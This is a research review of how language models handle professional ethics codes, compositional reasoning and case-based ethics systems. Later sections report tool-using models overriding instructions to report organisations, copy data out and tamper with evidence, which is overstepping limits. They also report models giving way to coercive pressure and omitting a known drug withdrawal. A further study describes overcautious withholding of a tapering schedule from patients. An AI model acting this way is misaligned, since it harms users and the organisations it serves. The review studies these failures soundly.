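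In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested which of these descriptions better fitted GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. They used multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem, which all require many small steps. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It solved almost all problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed all the working.

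The models were more likely to get a problem right if the training data contained the same partial calculations. When they multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of their correct answers followed working that contained at least one error, which suggests they had memorised many of the answers. These models are now obsolete, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Newer experiments, however, have isolated the difficulty more precisely.

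In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch, which let them control everything the models saw. They invented 100,000 people and wrote biographies giving each person's birthday, city of birth, university, subject, employer, place of work, one friend and one enemy. Half the people also appeared in sentences that combined two facts, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". The other half appeared only in biographies, and their friends and enemies all came from that same half. They then trained the models further on questions about three-quarters of the first half and tested them on everyone else.

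Without any combined sentences, the models answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly, but only 1% of questions that required two facts. The next table shows how different kinds of combined sentence affected accuracy on the two-fact questions.

| Combined sentences in training | Accuracy for people who appeared in them | Accuracy for people who did not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Friend named ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford") | 2% | 2% |
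| Friend not named | 54% | 1% |
| Both kinds, as sentences and as structured records | 76% | 1% |

None of the nine formats the researchers tried helped with people who had appeared only in biographies. Accuracy on questions that required three facts stayed at 1% to 2% for everybody. Even the 76% may overstate the models' ability to combine facts, because the extra sentences stated combined facts about those same people. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable method. Most of the experiments also favoured the models, because combined sentences made up about 70% of the training text. Professional writing probably contains a much smaller share.

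It is unclear how far this applies to conflicts of duty. The largest model had 774 million parameters, and the researchers did not try reinforcement learning, which may teach models to combine facts they have learned. The models also had to recall both facts from training and answer without written reasoning. Someone who describes Engineer A's situation to a model puts the facts in the prompt, and Karmim and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did not have the same trouble with facts supplied that way.

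However, *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models failed even when the prompt contained all the facts. The models had up to 8 billion parameters and had trained on up to a trillion tokens. Each prompt gave three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asked for a year that the model could find only by linking the two kinds of statement. Again, the models could not write out any reasoning. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and no model reliably did better. When the prompt stated the year directly, every model scored at least 99.1%. The paper says this ability emerges late in training, so much larger models may well have it.

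Researchers partly understand what goes wrong inside the model, which processes a prompt through a series of layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a model often identifies the intermediate item correctly, such as Marcus Halloway's friend, but its later layers do not use it. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, adds that the number of layers limits how many steps a model can take without writing anything down. Writing down the friend's name gets around this limit because the model then has only one fact left to look up. Similarly, a model that has written "the client refused to act, so the duty to notify applies" only has to rank that duty against confidentiality.

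### Does the architecture rule out exact reasoning?

Zhang argues that the design of language models prevents reliable rule-following, starting with how they represent words. A model stores each token as a list of numbers, which training adjusts to suit every context where the token occurs. "9.11" can be a date, a software version or a decimal, so its representation blends all three. When Zhang gave Llama 2 the words "9.11 is a", the continuations included "day" and "tragedy", whereas "9.9 is a" led to "number" and "decimal". By the same reasoning, the representation of "confidential" would blend its legal, medical and engineering uses, even though the exceptions to confidentiality differ between those fields.

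Zhang then argues that a model could not calculate exactly even with clean representations. Attention, one component of each layer, only takes weighted averages of what is already there, so another component, the feed-forward network, has to compute a product such as 43 × 78. But the networks Zhang analyses compute functions made of straight-line pieces, and multiplication is not such a function. He concludes that training makes them memorise answers instead. He adds that predicting text does not connect a description of a procedure with the ability to carry it out, because training treats both as text to predict.

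The point about multiplication shows only that one pass through such a network cannot multiply arbitrary numbers exactly. A model could still multiply large numbers the way schoolchildren do, using a memorised table of single-digit products and a written procedure. Zhang cites a proof that writing intermediate steps greatly expands what a model with a fixed number of layers can compute in principle, but he regards this as a workaround that leaves the defect in place. For someone who wants correct advice about Engineer A, it matters little whether the model reasons within its layers or in written steps.

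Accumulating errors are a more serious worry. If each step has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a chain of 100 steps is entirely correct only 37% of the time. Dziri and colleagues proved more general results in which a wrong final answer becomes almost certain as the chain grows. Their proofs assume that a model rarely recovers from a mistake.

Computer-checked mathematics removes that assumption. In September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Dozens of agents running a Claude model worked for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each of these had an independent 0.1% chance of containing an undetected error, the chance of a flawless proof would be less than one in a trillion. But Lean checked every step, so the agents could find their mistakes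 and try again. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Barry Zhang, Tianyi Peng and colleagues (2026) report that 1,000 agents later reproduced the result in 28.7 hours, with a proof one-seventh as long.

A sceptic could reply that people supplied much of the structure. The first proof followed a published simplification of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project, and Anthropic solved this with a platform that recorded which statements depended on which. In the repeat, the agents worked without the platform but started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas (minor theorems) from the earlier proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a grant to formalise the theorem, says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.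 AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis is a better answer to this objection because, as Anthropic notes, it produced new mathematics.

Much of the credit for the exact reasoning belongs to the agents, because they write the proofs and Lean mainly accepts or rejects them. A program that could only imitate the look of a proof would almost never get a long one accepted.

The general claim that language models cannot support exact symbolic reasoning is therefore false. The proofs don't refute Zhang's narrower claim about models without tools or reasoning aids. The experiment with birth years gives that narrower claim some support, at least for models of the size tested.

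### Reciting a rule and applying it

A model that can reason exactly may still not do so when an easier answer is available. In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) tested six models for this in medicine, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one example, a patient with diabetes and severe kidney disease takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. The main question is whether a statement about the expected benefits follows from this description, contradicts it, or does neither. A separate question tests whether the model can recognise that the dose is dangerous with such poor kidney function.

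On average, the models answered 92% of the separate questions correctly but only 25% of the main ones. They scored 4% on the type of main question that required considering the drug, dose, diagnosis and schedule together. Jullien and colleagues found that the models tended to check these conditions in pairs instead of all at once. An engineer's duty to notify the authorities also depends on several conditions together, so a model that checks them in pairs could give wrong advice about Engineer A.

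These figures probably exaggerate the gap. The test had only ten examples of each of its four question types, and the scoring is debatable. The paper defines a contradiction as two sentences that cannot both be true, yet its answer key lists "The treatment was effective" as contradicting a report of patients' results from a study with no comparison group. The treatment might still have worked, so "neither" seems a better answer, but a model that gave it would lose the mark.

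### Mathematics has a checker

Models can write enormous proofs and still apply familiar rules badly. The reason may be that mathematics is easier to check than ethics, though this has not been established. Lean shows immediately whether a step in a proof is valid. Developers can use that signal to reward correct reasoning during training, and a model can use it to correct itself while it works. Anthropic reports that Claude appears to use partly finished Lean proofs to check its own hypotheses. No program can check the whole of a decision like Engineer A's, so an answer that rests on a shortcut may go uncorrected.

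Some premises are well supported. Published decisions are scarce, and the older ones may be out of date. The board also mostly doesn't state how much weight each duty carries, as in the bridge case. It is less clear that professionals disagree about the answers. The board's opinions only occasionally include a dissent, but seven engineers chosen by one society's president may agree more than the profession does.

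The small number of published opinions may also matter less than it seems, because a model learns from textbooks, court judgments and ordinary arguments about right and wrong too. Human engineers manage with few published cases and no proof checker, although colleagues do correct them.

The evidence that a missing checker leads to worse reasoning is indirect. Pan and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 20 benchmarks in which asking models for written reasoning helped a great deal with mathematics and symbolic logic, but helped much less in other fields and sometimes did harm. This could be because models reason best where a computer can mark the answers, or because mathematical problems tend to have more steps to write down. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models on conflicts of duty, give only one of them feedback from a reliable checker, and compare them on new combinations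 of duties.

Researchers could build such a checker for part of the task. Once someone has settled the yes-or-no facts, a program can apply the two rules and the ranking from case 89-7 to grade a model's verdict on any of the 1,024 combinations. The program could not judge whether the client had really overruled Engineer A, or how to weigh duties that the code leaves unranked. Even on those questions, pairs of cases can reveal some errors without anyone knowing the right verdict. If a model changes its advice when only the age of the building changes, at least one of its answers rests on the wrong reason.

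## What do models do when a duty is at stake or the details change?

A perturbation test changes one detail of a case, such as the age of Engineer A's building, and checks whether the answer changes when, and only when, it should. Researchers have run tests like this on language models for several professions. Others have asked models to help professionals break their professional codes, or have pressured them to give way. Models mostly do well when asked what a professional should do, but often do badly when asked to carry out the work.

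### Familiar cases with a changed fact

Famous dilemmas are a good place to look for pattern completion, because a model has probably seen many discussions of them that end the same way. In July 2025, a team from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and other institutions reported that even the most advanced models of the time could make surprisingly simple mistakes on altered versions of well-known medical ethics dilemmas. The team took inspiration from Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which contrasts quick, intuitive reactions with slower analysis.

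An equivalent version of case 89-7 would have the client tell the city about the wiring and then ask Engineer A to send the inspectors the report. A model that recognised the story and argued at length about breaking a confidence would be answering the original case instead of the changed one. Such a mistake fits the shortcut explanation well, since the prompt contains every fact the model needs. But models are especially likely to repeat the usual ending of a famous case, so mistakes on famous cases are a poor guide to how often models go wrong on new ones.

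Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) assembled 50 new clinical dilemmas for *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, each with two medically reasonable recommendations, such as detaining a psychiatric patient or discharging them. A language model drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 drafts they reviewed. The researchers then edited the sentences that carried the ethical considerations and put the edited cases to three leading models. Rewording these sentences changed fewer than 9% of the models' decisions on average, compared with 3% when the researchers asked again without changing the case. Reversing the sentences' ethical meaning changed 23%.

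The models therefore responded much more to meaning than to wording, which counts against the idea that they only match surface text. It is harder to tell whether 23% is high enough. When a decision stayed the same, the reversed sentences may not have been decisive, or the model may have ignored something that mattered. Professional codes help distinguish these cases because they state which facts matter.

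### Learning the exceptions

*ContextAdapt* uses codes in this way. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi developed 107 scenarios about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality from their table of norms in medicine, law, finance and national security. Eighty test a default rule, 24 test an exception, and three concern contested norms and don't count towards the score. Twelve models answered each scenario ten times, with instructions to decide rather than refuse.

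The exceptions come in sets of three cases. In one set, a solicitor may act without a client's instructions if reasonable efforts to get them have failed. In the first case, the client is unconscious in hospital, a filing is due today, and everyone would agree on what to file, so the solicitor should file it. In the second, the client has missed two calls but nothing is urgent, so the solicitor should keep trying. In the third, which is borderline, the client has been out of reach for two days, a deadline is close, and a new development has made the client's last instruction look unwise. A model that had learned only "follow the client's instructions" would get the first case wrong, and one that had learned "act if you can't reach the client" would get the second wrong.

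On average, the models' decisions matched the codes 95.9% of the time, but a model that always applied the default rule would score at least 85%. It would match all 80 default scenarios and the eight in which the exception's conditions were not met, which make up 88 of the 104 scored scenarios, even if it got every borderline one wrong. The results for the exceptions are more informative. The models wrongly stuck to the default rule in only 3.5% of the relevant responses and wrongly applied an exception in 1.3%. So they had learned much more than the default rules, which is evidence against the view that language models can't handle exceptions.

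The models were worse at giving the profession's reasons. They cited the relevant professional framework in only 46.1% of their answers, appealed to an abstract value such as honesty in 42.1%, and appealed to ordinary moral intuition in 10.7%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cited the relevant framework most often (76.9%) and Gemma 2 27B least often (25.6%).

A low share need not mean poor judgment, since a person can also do the right thing without quoting the code.

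ContextAdapt's scoring of reasons is also shaky. The three language models that did the scoring were among the models under test. One of them, Command A, found the right framework in only 28.9% of answers, while the other two found it in about half.

### When the harm sounds worse

In a second experiment, the same researchers tested whether models change their answers when the governing rule stays the same. They wrote eight versions of each of 18 basic scenarios, varying whether the stakes were high or low, whether the text named the profession, and whether the model had to decide or only advise. Naming the profession and changing the model's role each moved the score by about one percentage point. Raising the stakes increased it from 83.4% to 93.7%, although the high-stakes and low-stakes versions were meant to stay on the same side of any threshold in the codes.

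That average combines two opposite effects. Doctors owe patients candour whether the stakes are high or low. Llama 3.1 70B told the patient every time when the stakes were high, but its score fell to 8.8% when they were low. For medical confidentiality, the doctor should have kept the secret in both versions, and ten of the twelve models did worse when the stakes were high. Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5% at low stakes to 30.0% at high stakes. More serious harm made the models more likely to disclose in both kinds of case, which raised their scores for candour and lowered them for confidentiality.

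A shortcut based on severity, much like the rule "if the text mentions a danger, advise disclosure", would produce this result. In NSPE's bridge case, a model using this shortcut would probably have told the engineer to go to another authority because a police officer had died, even though the defect was only suspected.

The models may instead have applied a different threshold from the researchers for how serious a harm must be to justify breaking medical confidentiality. No doctor checked that the high-stakes versions fell short of that threshold. If a model treated them as crossing it, any mistake lay in applying a vague clause to the facts. This explanation works less well for the duty of candour, which has no such threshold.

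The size of the effect is also uncertain. Eighteen basic scenarios covered 12 combinations of value and field, so many results depend on one or two scenarios. The largest drop was in an older model, but Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also fell from 100% to 19.7% on honesty in law when the stakes were low. Another large drop, on keeping national security secrets, disappears if GPT-5.6 Luna is the only scorer.

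### Requests to break a code

Professionals also sometimes ask models to write things that would breach their professional code. *TenetBench* tests this with 15 Russian codes, including those for auditors, notaries and nurses. The researchers used a language model to turn clauses from these codes into 3,433 requests that conflict with them. For example, a professional might ask for a client statement that gives only a total where the code requires separate items. Each request has a legitimate twin with the same setting and people.

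The researchers tested 14 combinations of model and reasoning setting on 279 of the conflicting requests and 396 legitimate ones. Eleven of the 14 wrote text that broke the clause for more than 60% of the conflicting requests. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, avoiding a breach 84.9% of the time, followed by Qwen3.6-27B at 71.7% and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 60.9%. The lowest score was 11.8%. Most breaches came without a warning, and when a model warned but didn't refuse, it still broke the clause 73% of the time. Counting warnings would therefore be a bad way to measure whether a model follows a code.

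The better models refused more of the conflicting requests but rarely refused their twins, so they weren't simply refusing more of everything. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 187 of the 279 conflicting requests but only seven of their twins, and no configuration refused more than eight twins. The conflicting requests tended to be longer, which could have helped the models recognize them, but the models still told the two apart about as well when the researchers compared only pairs of similar length.

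The next table gives the share of answers that avoided a breach. Prohibitions and obligations overlap with the other categories, so a request can count in two rows.

| Type of clause | Requests | All 14 configurations | Best three | Other eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 42 | 61.1% | 89.7% | 53.2% |
| Misleading communication | 29 | 36.7% | 79.3% | 25.1% |
| Conflict of interest | 77 | 25.2% | 65.4% | 14.3% |
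| Following procedures | 48 | 23.2% | 67.4% | 11.2% |
| Prohibitions | 125 | 38.2% | 73.1% | 28.7% |
| Obligations | 130 | 26.4% | 70.5% | 14.3% |

The models did the work without a breach in 43.5% of confidentiality cases, compared with 9.6% of the others. Refusals don't explain the difference, because the models refused about 18% of requests in both groups. The researchers think general safety training teaches models to protect privacy and that the habit carries over. The tasks may also explain part of the difference. A model can often write a useful letter without including the secret, but it has no acceptable way to fulfill a request to hide a conflict of interest.

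The eleven weaker configurations respected prohibitions twice as often as obligations. A request to do something forbidden usually describes the forbidden act, but a request to breach an obligation may only ask for something to be left out, which looks like ordinary editing. A model that relies on visible signs of wrongdoing will miss the breach. In the bridge case, the agency made such a request when it asked the engineer to leave an observation out of the final report, although the board accepted that omission.

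The same result could occur if the models didn't know the duty. They saw only the request, without the clause or the code, and some may never have learned what a Russian notary has to itemise. TenetBench therefore can't show that a model knew a duty and failed to apply it. The weaker models do agree with the best one, Claude Sonnet 5, about which requests look wrong, since 251 of their 274 refusals were of requests it also refused.

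More reasoning did not fix the problem in the models the researchers tried. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score fell from 63.8% to 42.0% on 69 requests, and Qwen3.6-27B's fell from 71.4% to 52.9% on 70. Between them, the two models stopped refusing 44 requests. In 19 they found a way to do the work without a breach, but in 21 they gave a warning and broke the clause anyway, and in four they broke it without a warning. They had usually noticed the problem, so a failure to recognise it can't be the main explanation. On the questions about rivers, by contrast, writing out their reasoning led models to use what they knew.

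The scores call for caution, partly because the same base model, Qwen3.6-27B, generated the requests, judged the answers and came second. The researchers regenerated the requests with an unrelated model and concluded that any advantage for the Qwen family was at most 6.8 percentage points. They also ran what was in effect a perturbation test on the judge, replacing the clause with one from a different profession. This removed 91% of its findings of a breach, so those findings depended on the clause. But the judge also found breaches in 17% of answers to the legitimate twins, and human specialists flagged a similar share of those they checked, so some of the twins were evidently not entirely legitimate.

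TenetBench also covers only part of professional ethics. The researchers judged that a piece of text could breach only about one in five of the 745 clauses they sampled. Engineer A's failure to contact the authorities, for instance, was an omission outside any document. Each request concerns one clause, so the test never requires a model to decide which of two duties should give way. If the weaker models' tendencies did carry over to Engineer A's case, both tendencies would favour silence, because confidentiality is the duty those models respect most and notifying the authorities is an obligation. The severity effect in ContextAdapt would favour disclosure. Neither study shows which tendency would be stronger.

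### Good advice, bad drafts

One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash took both tests. It matched the codes 97.8% of the time in ContextAdapt but avoided a breach only 28.7% of the time in TenetBench. This comparison can't isolate a cause because the tests differ in language, codes, scoring and instructions. The task is also different, since the model has to identify what the professional should do in ContextAdapt but write the document itself in TenetBench.

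*To Whom Do Language Models Align?*, a study from May 2026, covers 7,136 legal and medical scenarios in which the demands of users, institutions and professional standards conflict. For example, a hospital administrator may tell a medical AI to cut costs in a way the evidence doesn't support. The ten leading models in the study upheld professional standards when asked for advice, but frequently failed to when asked to carry out a task with identical content, such as drafting a document. Whether they favored the user or the institution also differed between medicine and law, and between model families.

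A difference between medicine and law need not be a mistake, since the two professions' codes differ, but the gap between advising and drafting is much harder to defend. In case 84-5, NSPE's board decided that an engineer who had given sound safety advice was still wrong to carry on after the client refused to follow it. That decision weighs against the similar argument that a drafting assistant should assume the professional has already thought about the ethics.

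Models are more likely to overstep their limits under pressure. *Cannot, Should Not, Did Anyway* describes a test with 221 clinical scenarios validated by physicians. In some, the model lacks the information to answer, and in others, ethics or professional rules forbid it to comply. Ten leading models recognised nearly all of these limits under little pressure, but most complied in cases they had previously refused when the instructions took on a coercive institutional tone. The ethical and professional limits weakened by about 20 percentage points more than the limits due to missing information.

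This suggests that models treat duties as more negotiable than facts, which could be partly reasonable. A hospital can't supply missing information by demanding an answer, but it can sometimes authorise an act that would otherwise be forbidden. A model may have learned that institutions often have this power and assumed it in cases where they don't.

Models don't give in to everybody, though. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) reports on AI agents that made audit judgments while other people tried to influence them. Auditing standards state plainly that a client's opinion is not evidence, and the agents almost never moved towards the figure the client's management wanted. They yielded even less when the client tried to tempt them with a job offer. Earlier research found that career and financial incentives do pull human auditors towards the client.

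When the pressure came from inside the audit firm, some models yielded more than others, and the GPT-6 and Claude models reacted differently to a superior's hint at promotion. The standards treat a partner's review comment as a legitimate contribution to the audit, and the ethics code largely leaves accountants to decide how to respond to such a hint. The models therefore followed the profession's rules where these were explicit and differed where they left room for judgment, which is roughly what one would expect from someone who knew the rules.

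Some models go too far in the other direction. *Investigating Alignment Conflicts in Tool-Calling Enabled LLMs* tested open-source, tool-using models in 128 scenarios across 16 domains. When they processed documents that suggested wrongdoing by an organisation, the models overrode their instructions up to 47.7% of the time. They reported the organisation to outsiders, copied data out of its systems and tampered with evidence. An engineer's AI agent that did this over a suspicion would break the client's confidence when NSPE's board might well have told the engineer to wait. After the researchers removed the models' trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, the models reported organisations to outsiders less often, which suggests that safety training contributes to the behaviour.

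### Dilemmas that the code leaves open

The standard framework in medicine lists four principles and deliberately doesn't rank them: autonomy, beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. A test of how models weigh these principles can't have an answer key, so Chandak and colleagues compared 12 models with 25 US physicians on their 50 dilemmas, asking each model ten times per case.

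The physicians often disagreed, and in 24 of the cases neither option won the support of more than 70% of them. Eleven of the 12 models each gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases, and they were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians. Their responses usually mentioned values on both sides, but even without the instruction to choose, about 99% of responses recommended one of the options.

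To estimate how much each value influenced these choices, the researchers labelled each option +1 if it promoted the value, −1 if it violated it and 0 if it did neither. They then found the weights that best predicted each decision-maker's choices. In an invented example, a doctor could treat a patient against the patient's will. Treatment promotes beneficence and violates autonomy, while respecting the refusal promotes autonomy and is neutral on beneficence. Subtracting the second option's labels from the first's gives +1 for beneficence and −2 for autonomy. If someone's weights are 0.6 for beneficence and 0.8 for autonomy, the total is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. The method converts this into a probability of 1/(1 + e), or about 27%, that the person chooses treatment.

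The researchers converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%. Autonomy's share was 43.7% for the physicians as a group, but between 6.1% and 12.8% for GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The other eight models fell within the range of the individual physicians.

The method assumes that each value has the same weight in every case, which a particularist like Dancy would deny. The researchers did not measure whether the weights change with the circumstances. The labels are also open to dispute, because when other physicians relabelled the cases, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of the labels on average. With the new labels, the full ranking of the four values stayed the same for only two of the 12 models, but the finding that some models are further from the physicians than others held up better.

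A consistent answer to an open question isn't necessarily a mistake, but it has a disadvantage when many people consult the same model. Patients who see different doctors will hear different views about how much autonomy should count, but if they all ask one model, they will mostly get its view. In case 82-5, NSPE's board left an open question to the engineer's conscience, and the models almost never did anything similar.

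Consistency is also weak evidence that a model has weighed anything, since a program that always answered "no" would be perfectly consistent. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) asked five models for yes-or-no answers to 60 very short dilemmas, three times each. Llama-3-8B, the weakest model in the main comparison, repeated its answer to each dilemma all three times. It approved only 16.7% of the proposed actions, while the other four approved between 38.9% and 44.4%. Across all pairs of models, the answers agreed 79% of the time, but the researchers defined no correct answers, so this doesn't show how often the models were right.

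### Shortcut, deference or omission?

A model may give bad advice about a duty because it relied on a superficial cue instead of the fact that mattered. It may also have been capable of giving the right advice but deferred to the user, or left out a relevant fact that it could have supplied. These explanations call for different remedies, and only the first supports the idea that models fail to capture the structure of professional duties.

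The evidence for omission is the most direct. In *To Whom Do Language Models Align?*, models failed mainly by producing harmful work without mentioning facts they demonstrably knew. In one case, a reasoning model noted in its written reasoning that a drug had the status "withdrawn", but under pressure from an authority it recommended the drug without mentioning this. Teaching the model more about drugs would not have helped, because it had already retrieved the relevant fact when it needed it.

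A model can omit information out of deference, which is a plausible cause in the case of the drug, but it can also do so out of caution. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) gave six models 60 clinical scenarios and collected 3,600 responses. Given the same clinical facts, a model with heavy safety training would give a physician a full schedule for gradually coming off benzodiazepines, a type of sedative, but refuse to give it to the patient who needed it. Nobody was pressing the model to withhold the schedule, and its answer changed because of who was asking.

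The effect of severity in ContextAdapt is the best evidence for a shortcut, because the same tendency to disclose helped in some cases and hurt in others. Deference doesn't explain this effect, since nobody in particular was demanding disclosure. The gap between advising and drafting does suggest deference, because only the request changed while the content stayed the same. The weaker models' trouble with obligations could be due to a shortcut or to ignorance of the codes.

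Shortcuts and deference are not sharply distinct, because doing what the user asks is usually right in training, and the request can become a cue that a model follows where it shouldn't. In practice, they differ in whether the model can give the right answer when asked directly. If it can, it already has the rule and has to be made to act on it; otherwise, it may need the rule in some other form.

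None of these studies tests exactly what case 89-7 requires. ContextAdapt changes the facts but examines one value at a time, TenetBench examines one clause at a time, and the clinical dilemmas involve principles that the medical profession has chosen not to rank. *To Whom Do Language Models Align?* comes closest, but its conflicts are mostly between what people want and what the profession requires. A closer test would give a model two duties that a code ranks, then change one fact at a time to see whether it puts the right duty first.

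The newest models might also do better. ContextAdapt, TenetBench and the two studies of clinical dilemmas did not test Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or any version of Gemini 4, and *To Whom Do Language Models Align?* came out before those models. The strongest Claude model in either ContextAdapt or TenetBench was Claude Sonnet 5, which TenetBench ran with minimal reasoning. The audit study did include GPT-6, and its agents did not give in to the client.

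## Can past cases and an ontology guide a language model?

An engineer who is unsure what the code requires can look up how the board decided similar cases. Since the 1990s, researchers have written programs that help with this through case-based reasoning, which means approaching a new problem by comparing it with ones already solved. The early programs needed someone to translate each case into symbols by hand. Language models can now do most of that translation, but it is much less clear whether they give better advice as a result.

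### Comparing dilemmas by their reasons

McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, described Truth-Teller, a program that compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. They called ethics a "weak analytic domain", a field where people have to argue for their decisions but can't prove them correct. Truth-Teller carries out only the comparison step of a procedure they drew from the medical ethicist Carson Strong. In the full procedure, a person finds, for each option, a clear case in which that option would be right, and then asks which of these cases the new one most resembles.

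Someone first has to describe each case to the program, listing the people involved, their relationships, the possible actions and the reasons for each action. The program has a list of about 80 kinds of relationship and a tree of reasons that branches from fairness, truthfulness, producing benefit and avoiding harm.

One comparison involves two people who must each decide whether to speak up. Victor is a young lawyer whose client needs a complex transaction that he has never handled. Terry coaches a children's baseball team and discovers halfway through the season that the star player is three months too old. The program starts by matching the reasons in the two cases. It loosely matches the client's right to know about Victor's inexperience with Terry's reason to enforce the rules of the game, because both are kinds of fairness. Terry's reason to set children an example of honesty has no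 match in Victor's case.

The program then adjusts the strength of the reasons. It marks Victor's reason of fairness as stronger than Terry's, because a client relies on a lawyer more than opposing players rely on a coach. Finally, it selects the points worth making and writes them in English. It argued that Victor had the stronger case for telling the truth because of the client's trust. It also argued the opposite, that Terry had the stronger case, because children were watching, the team had little to gain from silence, and none of Terry's reasons for honesty was selfish. It gave no verdict on what either of them should do.

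Truth-Teller compares the strength of two reasons without giving them numerical weights. A reason is stronger than its counterpart if more critical consequences depend on it. It is also stronger if it does better on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle, and worse on none. If one reason involves more trust and the other is more altruistic, the program ranks neither above the other.

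These measures would have missed the deciding point in NSPE's bridge case. People could have been hurt both in the apartment building and on the bridge, so the reason to avoid harm is about equally critical in both cases, and none of the measures records how well established the danger is. The program could have found this difference only if whoever described the cases had already noticed it and entered known and suspected dangers as different reasons.

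Five ethicists, including Strong, gave 20 of the program's comparisons marks out of ten, as they would grade undergraduates' short answers. The average marks were 6.3 for reasonableness, 6.2 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context. McLaren and Ashley had mixed in two comparisons written by people, which averaged 8.2, 7.7 and 7.8. Two of the program's comparisons beat the weaker human one on all three measures. That is encouraging for a program from 1995, but two human comparisons are too few for a reliable benchmark, and they covered different pairs of cases than the program's did.

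Several of the ethicists complained that the program didn't handle hypotheticals. It treated the facts as fixed, so it couldn't explain how the comparison would change if, for example, Victor's client already knew about his inexperience. A perturbation test changes facts in this way to see how a language model's answer changes.

### Principles defined by cases

McLaren and Ashley then turned to NSPE's opinions. *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO* (1999) introduced a program that finds past cases and sections of the code to help engineers and students analyse a new case, though they must still reach the verdict themselves. The user enters the case as a chronology of facts in a restricted language. For case 89-7, the facts might be that Engineer A agrees to confidentiality, the client mentions the defects, Engineer A warns the client, and Engineer A does not tell the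 authorities. A quick search finds past cases with many of the same facts, and a slower one then compares how those facts are related.

Much depends on how the user describes the facts. One person might enter that the client refused to make repairs, and another that the client did not reply to the warning. The board's account of 89-7 gives some support to both descriptions. McLaren and Ashley built a web tool to make descriptions more consistent, and tested how sensitive the quick search was to small variations in them.

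SIROCCO relies on an idea that McLaren developed in a 2003 article. A code rarely defines its abstract terms, but each time the board applies a section to a case, it connects the section to particular facts. Together, these connections give the section a meaning that no definition states. For example, Case 89-7 connects the duty to protect the public with a client who admits to violations in an occupied building. In Case 97-13, by contrast, a pavement inspector's suspicion about a bridge wall was not enough to require a report to another authority. An engineer who learns about a new danger can ask which of the two cases it resembles more.

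McLaren (2006), in *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, argued that ethical principles are too abstract for formal deduction. This claim is too strong for professional codes, because deduction can combine the clauses once someone has settled how they apply to the facts. Precedents can help settle that, for example by showing when a client has "overruled" an engineer.

However, a program that learns from precedents needs the board's reasons as well as its verdicts. Someone who saw only the facts and verdicts in 89-7 and 97-13 might conclude that engineers have to report a danger only if they have signed a confidentiality agreement, but the board's discussion rules this out.

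### ProEthica's nine components

Christopher Rauch and Rosina Weber of Drexel University have used language models to extract this kind of information from NSPE's opinions. Their earlier paper with colleagues on military medicine, *Role-Based Ethics for Decision-Maker Alignment* (Rauch, Molineaux and colleagues, 2025), proposed checking a program's decisions about wounded soldiers against official guidelines, while allowing departures that similar past decisions justified. *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* (Rauch, 2025) then presented an early version of ProEthica, a system that uses codes and precedents to help professionals make ethical decisions without replacing their judgment.

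*ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) relies on an ontology, a formal vocabulary of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them. The paper divides a case into nine kinds of component. A professional role gives rise to abstract principles, which lead to concrete obligations. States describe the situation, and resources describe the knowledge available in it. Events prompt actions, while capabilities describe what the professional can do and constraints describe what they may not do.

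The language model goes through a case three times. It extracts roles, states and resources on the first pass, principles, obligations, constraints and capabilities on the second, and actions and events on the third. Each later pass uses the earlier results, so the model has a list of the people involved when it looks for their obligations. On the third pass, it also records the order of events and what caused what.

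The next table shows how many items the model extracted from case 24-2, which concerns an engineer's use of AI. The last column shows how the same scheme might describe Engineer A's situation in case 89-7.

| Component | Pass | Items in case 24-2 | Possible example from case 89-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | 1 | 4 | Engineer; client |
| States | 1 | 16 | The report is confidential |
| Resources | 1 | 29 | Section II.1.c of the code |
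| Principles | 2 | 18 | Public safety is paramount |
| Obligations | 2 | 18 | Notify the authorities of a danger |
| Constraints | 2 | 18 | Do not disclose a client's information without consent |
| Capabilities | 2 | 20 | Can judge whether a structure is sound |
| Actions | 3 | 7 | Engineer A warns the client |
| Events | 3 | 3 | The client mentions the defects |

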